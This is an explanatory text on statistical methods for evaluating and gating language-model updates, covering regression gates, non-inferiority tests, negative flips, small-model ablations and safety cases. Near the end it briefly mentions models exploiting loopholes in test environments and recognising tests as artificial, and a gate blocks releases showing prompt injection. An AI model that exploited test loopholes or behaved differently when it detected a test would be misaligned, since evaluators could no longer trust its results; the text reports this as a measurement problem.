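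*Anytime-valid* tests let the developer check the results after every task, without a set schedule. The developer starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each discordant task, bets a fifth of the current money on the incumbent at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the models are equally good, the bets make no profit on average, and the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as it reaches $20 and declare the new model worse than the incumbent. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) gives the general form of this probability bound, Ville's inequality.

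After the 40 wins and 25 losses in the invented example, the money stands at

$$1.2^{40}\times0.8^{25}\approx5.6$$

This amount is an *e-value*, and its reciprocal, 0.18, is a p-value that stays valid whenever the developer stops. It is larger than the 0.04 from the ordinary one-sided test because it allows for stopping at any time. If another 500 tasks split the same way, the money would reach about $31, enough to declare a loss. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the developer can stop at whichever one is narrow enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and *CELEUS* (2026) build such sequences for a single model's benchmark score.

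In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine e-values with a version of Holm's procedure to account for both repeated looks at the results and comparisons of many pairs of models. They ran ten models 20 times each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the ranking over all runs, but only in the order of the same three closely matched models. Their method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs and left those three models unranked. In their simulations, paired t-tests with an ordinary Holm correction exceeded the 5% error rate under repeated looks. The method's error-rate guarantee covers only the questions in the benchmark.

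The developer can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever model is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In an illustrative evaluation with 200 tasks and ten trials of each, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials, depending on the settings, without changing the overall conclusions. It stops less readily when a model's success rate is close to zero, because stopping early could miss a rare but important success.

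## What rule should a regression gate apply?

A regression gate has to turn an uncertain estimate into a decision. Let $D$ be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, $s$ the standard error of that difference and $e$ the tolerance. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three rules:

- The *point-estimate rule* passes the candidate if the measured loss is within the tolerance, $D \ge -e$.
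- The *no-detected-harm rule* passes it unless the data show a loss larger than the tolerance. The condition for passing is $D + zs \ge -e$.
- The *non-inferiority rule* passes it only if the data rule out a loss larger than the tolerance. The condition is $D - zs \ge -e$.

With $z = 1.645$, $D + zs$ and $D - zs$ are one-sided 95% bounds on the true change. In the invented 500-task example, $D$ is −3 points and $s$ is about 1.6. Suppose the developer had set a tolerance of 2 points before running the test:

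| Rule | Number to compare with −2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | −3.0 | Block |
| No detected harm | −0.4 | Pass |
| Non-inferiority | −5.6 | Block |

These data are consistent with a true loss of only 0.4 points, but also with a loss of 5.6. Given that uncertainty, the candidate passes under the no-detected-harm rule but fails under the non-inferiority rule.

A noisier test has a larger $s$. This makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass, because the rule adds $zs$ to the candidate's result. The table shows how often each rule would pass a candidate that is truly 5 points worse and one that is exactly as good as the incumbent, if the two models disagree on 13% of tasks as in the example:

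| Rule | True change | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 5 points worse | 20% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| No detected harm | 5 points worse | 79% | 41% | 2% |
| Non-inferiority | 5 points worse | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Point estimate | None | 71% | 89% | 99% |
| No detected harm | None | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Non-inferiority | None | 14% | 34% | 80% |

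The non-inferiority rule instead gives a developer with a good candidate a reason to run more tasks.

*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes ruling out a loss larger than a set margin from failing to detect a loss. It tests whether a system that adds specialist knowledge to models' prompts harms their answers on unrelated subjects. A judge scored answers with and without the system from 0 to 5, and the margin, fixed in advance, was 0.25 points. For one model, the 95% interval for the change ran from 0.00 to +0.13, which rules out a loss larger than the margin. In a separate test of five models, the worst subgroup had only 40 pairs of answers and an interval from −0.63 to +0.05. The paper describes that result as no detected regression and does not claim that the answers are equally good.

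### How many tasks the non-inferiority rule needs

The power formula for an ordinary comparison needs two changes here. The test is one-sided, so 1.645 replaces 1.96, and the distance that matters is the gap between the candidate's true change $\Delta$ and the limit $-e$:

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\,V}{(\Delta+e)^2}$$

If the candidate and the incumbent are equally good and disagree on 13% of tasks, the variance $V$ is 0.13. With a tolerance of 2 points, the developer needs about 2,010 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing the candidate. The number depends heavily on how good the candidate really is:

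| True change | Tasks for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 point better | 890 |
| None | 2,010 |
| 1 point worse | 8,040 |
| 2 points worse | No number is enough |

A candidate whose loss exactly equals the tolerance passes 5% of the time, however many tasks the developer uses. A candidate that loses half as much is acceptable by the developer's standard, but few suites could show that its loss is within the tolerance.

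Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed. Under the split between data noise and prediction noise assumed earlier, about 600 tasks with ten trials each would be enough for an equally good candidate, although this takes three times as many trials in total. A better candidate would also need fewer tasks, without the extra trials.

### Gates that check every slice

A tolerance on the overall score can't protect a small slice, such as the security repairs in the earlier example. A slice can also be a quality of the output. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared code from successive models separately on correctness, running speed and common errors. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5-turbo at including the imports and declarations its code needed. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, was up to 80% worse than GPT-4o on execution time.

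A slice-wise gate sets a tolerance for each slice and releases the candidate only if it passes the non-inferiority rule in all of them. Unlike a search for losses in 20 slices, this gate needs no correction for the number of slices. Suppose a candidate's loss exceeds the tolerance in Hindi but not in 31 other languages. To be released, it has to pass the Hindi test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring it to pass the other 31 tests can only lower the chance of release, whether or not their results are related to the Hindi one. Statisticians call this an *intersection–union test*.

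Zhang and colleagues simulated this case. One slice had lost 2.2 points against a tolerance of 2, every other slice had gained 8, and each slice had 512 examples. They ran 20,000 trials for each number of slices and counted how often each rule released the harmful candidate:

| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
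| Non-inferiority (exact test) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

This version of the no-detected-harm rule gets worse with more slices because its Bonferroni correction then requires stronger evidence of harm in any one slice before the gate blocks anything.

The 99.7% looks worse than it is, since the harmful slice is only 0.2 points beyond the tolerance, which hardly any developer would mind. But the rule also misses losses that do matter. With 32 slices of 512 examples each, it blocks a release only when a slice scores at least about 4.6 points below the incumbent, so it would miss a true loss of that size about half the time.

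Requiring a candidate to pass on every slice reduces the gate's statistical power. If an equally good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent slices, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to 80% with a 2-point tolerance would take about 4,350 tasks per slice, or 43,500 in total. Most developers will have to accept wider tolerances on small slices. If a slice has 50 security repairs and the two models' results differ on 13% of them, the tolerance would have to be about 13 points for an equally good candidate to have an 80% chance of passing that slice. That is a wide margin for security work, so developers have a good reason to write more security tasks.

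The developer does need a correction when trying several candidates on the release tasks and shipping any that pass. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerance. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials without a correction, and in 3.0% with a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates. Real checkpoints of one training run resemble one another more than these simulated candidates did, so testing many of them would probably increase the chance of a false pass by less. The developer can also avoid the correction by using separate development data to choose a single candidate to test, or by fixing the order of candidates in advance, testing each at the full 5% level and stopping at the first failure.

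The evidence for these gates comes mostly from simulations in which the researchers knew the true change. When Zhang and colleagues tried a gate on real data, with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the incumbent in all five runs. It also kept the incumbent in a second experiment, even though further training had raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. Each digit was a slice with 35 to 37 test examples and a tolerance of 3 points. The gate used Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any score with a fixed range but does not use pairing. With 36 examples and a 5% error rate, it subtracts about 41 points from the measured change. A candidate therefore had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right about 95% of the time. The experiment shows that the fallback of keeping the incumbent works,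 but nobody has yet shown that a gate this strict would accept useful updates to a large language model.

### Setting the tolerance

The developer can start setting the tolerance by estimating how a loss would affect users. If a product handles a million requests a day and the suite resembles those requests, a 2-point loss means about 20,000 more failures every day. The developer can also keep the tolerance below the incumbent's improvement over the previous version. If that improvement was 3 points, a 3-point tolerance would allow the next release to lose all of it.

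Percentage points are a poor unit for setting tolerances on rare failures. A 2-point tolerance may be reasonable for coding tasks, but it would let a violation rate rise from 0.1% to 2.1%. A 0.1-point tolerance would still let the rate double, and showing that an equally safe candidate meets that tolerance would take roughly 12,000 harmful requests.

Some gates use a fixed minimum score instead of a tolerated loss. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a marketing assistant, with minimums of 80% for completed tasks and 95% for safety tests. The task minimum was set a safety margin below the scores of early runs, which were about 92% to 95%. A build that narrowly misses a minimum goes to a person for review, and one that scores below 70% of the minimum is rejected. Over 38 runs, the gate identified two severely broken builds. But a version could fall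 from 95% to 80% on completed tasks and still pass, and the rule doesn't account for noise, although the suite had only 59 to 133 scenarios. A minimum score is useful in addition to a comparison with the incumbent, but is a weak substitute for it.

Losses within the tolerance also add up. Five releases that each lose an acceptable 2 points leave users with a model 10 points worse. *OmniPilot* (2026), a tool that predicts how fast language models will run on different processors, has a gate that lets its prediction error rise by at most 0.5 percentage points per update. The gate allowed one update that raised the error from 5.89% to 6.19%, and it would allow a second rise of the same size, even though the total would then exceed half a point. To prevent this, the developer can compare every candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the incumbent, or set a budget for the total loss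 over a year.

Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that the candidate is better at anything. If the update is supposed to improve mathematics, the gate should also require a significant gain in mathematics.

### Failures that should block at any count

For some failures no tolerance makes sense. If a candidate gives one customer another customer's medical records during a test, nobody needs a p-value.

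*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an IT consultancy uses to assess systems that answer questions using a company's documents. The gate blocks a release if it finds even one failure from a fixed list of critical failures, which includes leaked personal data, leaked passwords or keys, and signs of prompt injection (text that tricks the model into following an outsider's instructions). It does so even if someone has mistakenly set the check for that failure to "observe only".

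*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) similarly treats a policy violation, such as asking a customer for a password, as a failure that no average score can offset. To test the gate, Maiorano removed key safety rules from the prompt of a system that routes support tickets. The gate blocked the change on both sets of tickets. The test was easy because the share of policy-compliant answers had fallen by more than 90 percentage points.

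A rule that blocks a release after any critical failure gets harder to pass as the number of trials grows. A model that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has a 97% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, but only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000. The developer therefore has to fix the number of trials in advance so that a team can't pass by testing less. Because judges flag some harmless answers, a person should confirm each critical failure before it blocks a release. The list of critical failures should stay short and contain only those that the developer would delay a launch to fix.

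### Tasks that the new model has stopped passing

A *negative flip* is a task that the old model passed and the new one fails. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers by Yan and colleagues, proposed measuring the rate of these flips. The invented example has 40, which is 8.0% of all tasks or 9.8% of those the old model passed. *ELODI* (2022) divides by all samples, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by only those the old model got right.

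An unchanged average can hide many negative flips, because new successes cancel them out. In one example from *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024), updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2 moved accuracy on a multiple-choice test only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but the negative flip rate was 10.3%. A user who had learned which questions the old model could handle would have found some of that knowledge wrong after the update. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an add-on to the new model that encouraged it to keep the old model's correct answers, which reduced the rate to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. But the add-on slightly increased negative flips in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, which had raised accuracy on another test by about 8 points with only 3.1% negative flips.

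Training the new model from the old one's weights does not prevent negative flips, as *Positive-Congruent Training* had already found for image classifiers. Large improvements don't prevent them either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether search results are relevant. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 nearly doubled the exact-match score but lost 6.7% of earlier successes. An update of Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. As the title of *No Universal Signal* suggests, developers have no general way to predict which answers will flip, so they have to rerun the old tasks.

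Some negative flips are only prediction noise. Under the noise split assumed for the example, about 25 tasks would pass on the incumbent's first run and fail on its second, so the candidate's 40 negative flips should be compared with 25 rather than zero. Flips inside one component of a system may also matter less than they seem to. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced the search component of a question-answering system. In one comparison, the new component failed to find useful passages for 143 questions on which the old one had succeeded, but only 24 of those questions went from a right answer to a wrong one. The model had already answered most of the others incorrectly.

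A gate can limit negative flips directly. In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated an agent that screens bank customers and has to adapt when the rules change. The gate accepts a change to the agent if it significantly reduces the targeted kind of error and breaks no more than 0.5% of the cases handled correctly before. A limit of zero would reject almost any change, because the simulated agent makes random errors and a few previously correct answers will turn wrong.

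The gate accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on separate data. Akhtyamov then replaced it with a check that only looked for fewer visible errors in recent cases, and that check let through 309 harmful changes. Analysts reviewed every customer the agent flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so an agent that flagged fewer people appeared to be improving. In the hardest setting, though, the original gate's 0.5% limit blocked the correct change in half of the runs. The simulation contained no language model, and its list of possible changes always included the right one.

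### Gates in working systems

Software teams have long used continuous integration, in which a server automatically tests every code change. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) adapted it to machine learning in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, and to their knowledge their system was the first to do so. A developer writes the release condition in a small formal language and states how reliable the verdict must be, and the system calculates how many labelled examples it needs. One of their targets was an error of at most one accuracy point with 99.9% reliability, using about 2,000 labels per test. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 34,500 labels to measure even a single model's accuracy that well. The system needs fewer labels because it uses methods designed for particular kinds of condition, which reduce the number by up to a factor of 100 for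 some common conditions.

A recent gate, described by Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, belongs to a system that repeatedly trains a language model on tasks generated and checked by software. It releases a new version only if all four of these checks pass:

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Improvement | A one-sided sign test against the current model is significant at 0.05, and the candidate solves at least as many tasks |
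| Retention | Accuracy on the held-out tasks of every earlier release falls by no more than 5 points |
| General ability | Accuracy on a fixed general suite falls by no more than 2 points |
| Serving | The production server loads the right version and agrees with the test software on at least 75% of up to eight tasks |

A check that did not run counts as failed. The gate requires statistical evidence for the improvement but applies the point-estimate rule to losses. It reports a 95% interval for the change in general ability but does not use it in the decision. A small suite can also make a limit stricter than the developer intended. On a general suite of 40 questions, one net lost answer is 2.5 points, so a 2-point limit allows no net loss. Schröder has since added a 200-question suite.

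The consultancy's gate calculates the probability that the candidate is worse than the incumbent by more than a tolerance, normally 3 points. It blocks the candidate if that probability is at least 80%. If the probability is lower but still at least 50%, or 40% in a stricter setting, a person reviews the candidate. Missing evidence can lead to a review but never to a pass. With a 2-point tolerance, the probability for the candidate in the invented example would be about 65%, so the candidate would go to review.

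A threshold of 50% is close to the point-estimate rule, since the probability that the true loss exceeds the tolerance is about 50% when the measured loss equals the tolerance. A non-inferiority test at the 5% level would pass a candidate only when that probability was below about 5%. This helps explain the modest results when Zeloni and colleagues simulated candidates that were 5 points worse. With 200 test cases, the stricter setting promoted 22% of them, compared with 29% for the point-estimate rule. The stricter setting also withheld 24% of the candidates that had not changed.

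The calculation ignores the pairing between the two models' results, which adds uncertainty and pulls the probability towards 50% from both sides. This sends more good candidates to review, but also some candidates that would otherwise be blocked, so Zeloni and colleagues are only partly right to defend the choice as conservative.

### After a failed gate

As a fallback, the developer keeps the incumbent, meaning the exact model and settings already in use. Zhang and colleagues point out that the incumbent needs no test, because its change relative to itself is zero by definition.

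The next step depends on why the gate failed. If even the upper bound of the change is below the tolerance, the candidate has regressed too far and needs repair. In the example, the range from −5.6 to −0.4 includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses, so the developer cannot yet tell whether the candidate has regressed too far. More tasks would help, but only if the developer chose a stopping plan before the first test.

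Rerunning the same test until it passes is a mistake. A candidate exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of passing on each independent attempt, and a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14. Zhang and colleagues treat a repaired candidate as a new attempt that needs new test data. The team can move the old release tasks to the development suite to help find out what went wrong. A team that expects several attempts a year should therefore write several sets of release tasks, or hold some back.

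### When a looser rule is better

Keeping the incumbent also carries risk. With 500 tasks and a 2-point tolerance, the non-inferiority rule would reject an equally good candidate about two-thirds of the time. If the candidate closes a security hole in the incumbent, users stay exposed while the developer collects more tasks. The developer might then accept a wider tolerance on coding style and require strong evidence only where a regression could do serious damage.

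Using one-sided 80% confidence bounds instead of 95% also reduces the number of tasks needed for an equally good candidate, from 2,010 to about 920. A candidate exactly at the tolerance would then pass 20% of the time, which may be reasonable if the developer can quickly detect problems in use and restore the old version within minutes.

During training, a developer may make dozens of small updates, and a very strict gate can stop progress. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) compared gates over 30 rounds of updates on question-answering and programming tasks. Of the two gates designed to avoid even one false acceptance over all the rounds, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all runs. A greedy gate accepted far more, but in one setting the score fell 8.48 points from its peak. The paper's own method, TRUST, limits the share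 of accepted updates that are mistakes, here to 30%. Its largest fall was 0.27 points, and it had the highest final score in four of the six settings.

Schröder unintentionally shows that a strict gate can reject real improvements. In the main experiment, the training loop used a looser gate than the release checks above and accepted any candidate with more wins than losses on its development tasks. Three of the 12 accepted updates had not reached the significance level that the system recorded, but all three were improvements on a separate exam of 889 programs. One of them had won 25 development tasks and lost 19, which is weak evidence, but it won 99 and lost 55 on the exam. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of gate, the exam did not confirm two of the 12 accepted updates as improvements.

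## How do small experiments decide what enters a training run?

Hardly any developer can afford to train a large model twice to learn which of two datasets is better, so the first gate comes before the large run starts. The developer tries each proposed change to the data, the architecture (the structure of the network) or the training settings on small models, and adopts only the changes that improve them. An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or alters one part of a training recipe to measure what that part contributes.

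Small models take little computation to train because training computation grows with both the number of weights and the number of tokens. A common approximation is 6 times the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that rule, training a model of 150 million weights on 15 billion tokens takes about 80,000 times less computation than training one of 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Olmo 3.

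### One comparison, from hypothesis to decision

Suppose a developer has a large collection of web pages and wonders whether to keep only the 10% that a classifier rates as most educational. The developer first writes down the hypothesis that, with the same amount of training text, training on the filtered pages will give a higher average score on ten question-answering benchmarks.

The developer then trains six models of 150 million weights, three on each corpus. The architecture, the number of tokens, the learning rate and the harness stay the same throughout. The three models trained on one corpus differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. These are the invented scores:

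| Corpus | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 41.0% | 41.6% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Filtered | 42.5% | 42.0% | 42.7% | 42.4% |

The gain is 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.27 from the variation between seeds. With only three runs on each side, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, from +0.3 to +1.9 points. This interval accounts for variation between training runs but not data noise.

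If the developer had changed the learning rate along with the filter, the gain could have come from either. The filter alone may make more than one change, such as removing most of the forum posts and much of the code. Separate ablations that remove only the forum posts or only the code would show which removal matters.

The filter also keeps only a tenth of the text. That is enough for the small models, but a large run might have to go through the filtered pages ten times. To imitate this, the developer can train new small models on 1.5 billion filtered tokens, repeated ten times. Training at a second size, such as 300 million weights, shows whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size. If the gain holds at the larger size but disappears when the pages repeat, the developer rejects the 10% filter for this run and tests a looser one.

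### How often small models pick the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how far data choices based on small experiments can be trusted. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three seeds for each combination. The corpora included well-known web collections, mixtures of them, filtered versions, and versions without code, mathematics or Reddit posts. Because they trained the largest size on every corpus, including those a developer would have rejected, they could check every choice against the alternative.

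Their measure, *decision accuracy*, is the share of pairs of corpora for which the small models pick the same winner as the large ones:

$$\text{decision accuracy}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal P}\mathbb I\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of all pairs, $\hat y$ is the score predicted from small models, and $y$ is the large model's average score over three seeds. The term $\mathbb I$ is 1 when the two signs match and 0 otherwise. Guessing would give 50%.

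Ranking the corpora by the scores of models with 150 million weights identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong. Many of these mistakes probably involved corpora of nearly equal quality, where a wrong choice matters little, but decision accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Some pairs may have no clear winner, because two large models trained on the same corpus with different seeds could have noticeably different scores. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points on most benchmarks.

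How well small models predict the ranking of large ones depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with 1/100,000 of the large models' computation could predict the ranking. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing unless they came from partly trained copies of the large models.

Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent on the small models. Going from 150 million to 1 billion weights multiplies computation by about 44, while going from the largest DataDecide models to a model like Olmo 3 multiplies it by about 1,800. Developers shouldn't assume that the 80% accuracy still applies over that larger step.

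A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computation spent on training it. Instead of ranking models at one size, a developer can train several sizes on each corpus, fit a curve and extend it to the planned run. The version that Magnusson and colleagues used by default has two steps:

$$L(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E\qquad\qquad \text{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b$$

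The first equation predicts the loss $L$, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from the computation $C$. The second converts loss into benchmark accuracy. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the small models. Unlike ranking, this method can in principle anticipate a *crossover*, in which one corpus is behind at small sizes and ahead at large ones. In practice, none of the eight variants tested made better decisions than a simple ranking for the same computation. Errors in fitting and extending the curves apparently offset the benefit of anticipating crossovers.

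### When the learning rate changes the winner

Holding every training setting constant can make a comparison of datasets unfair, because a setting may suit one dataset better than another. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that small changes in the learning rate can reverse the ranking of datasets. The paper compared rankings from GPT-2 Small with those from GPT-2 Large, at various learning rates for each.

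A simplified calculation for one training step suggests that which of two datasets is better can depend on the learning rate. With learning rate $\eta$, the improvement in the model's loss on separate text is approximately $a\eta-b\eta^2$. The first term is the gain from moving the model in the direction set by the training text, and the second is the amount lost by overshooting. Suppose dataset A has $a=1$ and $b=4$, and dataset B has $a=0.8$ and $b=1$. At a learning rate of 0.05, A improves the loss more than B, by 0.040 compared with 0.0375. At 0.1, B improves it more, by 0.07 compared with 0.06.

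DataDecide doesn't show how much this matters at larger sizes, because Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by a formula based on model size and did not tune it for each corpus. Their 80% figure therefore describes agreement between small and large models trained with preset settings. When a comparison is close, a developer can repeat it at two or three learning rates and distrust the result if it changes.

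### Signal and noise

A benchmark is useful for these choices if it separates good models from bad ones by more than its scores wobble. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this idea into a ratio that a developer can calculate from existing results:

$$\text{signal}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}\qquad\quad \text{noise}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the final } n \text{ checkpoints}}{\text{their mean}}$$

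The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by their mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last training checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores. Suppose 25 small models score between 30% and 36%, with a mean of 33%, and a typical model's last five checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, also with a mean of 33%. The signal is 6/33, or 18%, the noise is 0.6/33, or 1.8%, and the *signal-to-noise ratio* is 10.

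Scores can vary considerably between checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion weights, scores on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points. If the scores for two corpora differ by less than that, the winner may depend on which checkpoint the developer tests.

Retraining a model with a different seed would measure noise more directly than comparing checkpoints, but it requires a whole extra run. Heineman and colleagues tested whether checkpoints could be used instead by training 20 models of 1 billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

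They then used DataDecide's models of 60 to 750 million weights to predict the ranking of the largest ones. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted a benchmark's decision accuracy well, but their ratio had a correlation of $R=0.791$ with it, which accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. The correlation may be slightly too high, because they considered about 20 definitions of signal and chose the one with the highest correlation, though many others gave similar results.

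Noise also limits how accurately a scaling law can predict benchmark scores. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion weights on 30 benchmarks. The predictions tended to be worse on benchmarks where the larger model's score varied more over its last 30 checkpoints ($R=0.653$). If a score moves by 2% from one checkpoint to the next, a prediction within 1% of the final score is partly luck.

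### Why accuracy can hide progress in a small model

On a hard benchmark, small models may all score at chance, so accuracy can't rank the corpora they were trained on. The probability each model assigns to the right answer can still differ. Suppose one model assigns 2% to the right option and 5% to a wrong one, and a model trained on a better corpus assigns them 4% and 5%. Both choose the wrong option and score zero on that question, although the second model assigns twice as much probability to the right one.

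The effect is stronger when the model has to write a long answer. Suppose a programming problem has one acceptable solution of 100 tokens:

| Average probability of each correct token | Chance of writing the whole solution | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 0.152 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 0.074 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.014 |

The model in the second row would pass about one of 164 such problems, which is hard to distinguish from passing none. But the bits per token, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, have halved. Heineman and colleagues used a similar measure, *bits per byte*, which divides by the answer's length in bytes so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared. Lower values are better on both measures.

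Switching from the usual score to bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and reduced scaling-law error on 73%. These are some of the results for models of 150 million weights predicting models of 1 billion:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score → bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score → bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0% → 76.7% |
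| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0% → 90.0% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0% → 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3% → 72.7% |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 10.0 → 31.5 | 77.0% → 83.7% |

Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same metric for the small and large models, so the 90.0% for Minerva MATH means that small models can predict which large model will have fewer bits per byte, not necessarily which one will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether the small models' probabilities predict the large models' accuracy, which is harder. For the two programming benchmarks, decision accuracy rose from about chance to 80%. For two mathematics benchmarks, it stayed near chance and exceeded 80% only when they judged the large models by probability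 as well.

The advantage of probabilities also fades as models grow. Accuracy tended to become a better predictor than the raw probability of the right answer during the last tenfold increase in computation before the target size. A developer whose small models already score well above chance can use accuracy.

### Dropping noisy subtasks and averaging checkpoints

Many benchmarks combine subtasks of uneven quality. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and kept the best 16, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full benchmark. On AutoBencher, a benchmark generated by a language model, keeping six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. A low ratio may also indicate faulty questions. An earlier audit found 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, and 10 of them were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios.

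Dropping subjects can hide losses, and decision accuracy doesn't measure this. If law is a noisy subject and the developer removes it, the suite no longer detects when a corpus makes the model worse at law. A safer approach is to use the reduced set to choose between corpora and the full set to find losses.

Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints requires only some extra testing. It raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% for models with 60 million weights that were already scored in bits per byte. HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, gained 1.6 points, but five of the 16 individual knowledge benchmarks in the paper's main results got slightly worse. Averaging the small models' checkpoints also reduced the error of scaling laws on 20 of 30 benchmarks and roughly halved it on GSM8K.

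### Abilities and behaviour that small models lack

Better metrics help when an ability develops gradually and only the score jumps, but not when small models show no sign of the ability. For instance, researchers may be unable to study how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes over a long task if the small model they are testing cannot finish the first step.

*DataDecide* and *Signal and Noise* both concern pretraining data and benchmark scores, so neither shows that a choice made on small models carries over to reinforcement learning. It might not, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to build on. If a small model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts and training allows eight attempts per task, there is a 99% chance that all eight fail and the model learns nothing from the task. A larger model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one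 success in eight attempts. A set of training tasks that looks useless in the small run could therefore work well in the large one.

Safety behaviour raises a similar problem, because a model too weak to find a loophole in its test environment can't show whether it would exploit one. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial, and evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor.

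Developers use smaller runs to help decide what enters a larger one. OpenAI's smaller-scale training in August 2026 was meant to provide "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This example doesn't show how well small runs predict the behaviour of large ones.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

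For the most capable models, a better benchmark score may no longer be enough to justify a run. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying advanced AI systems.

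In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

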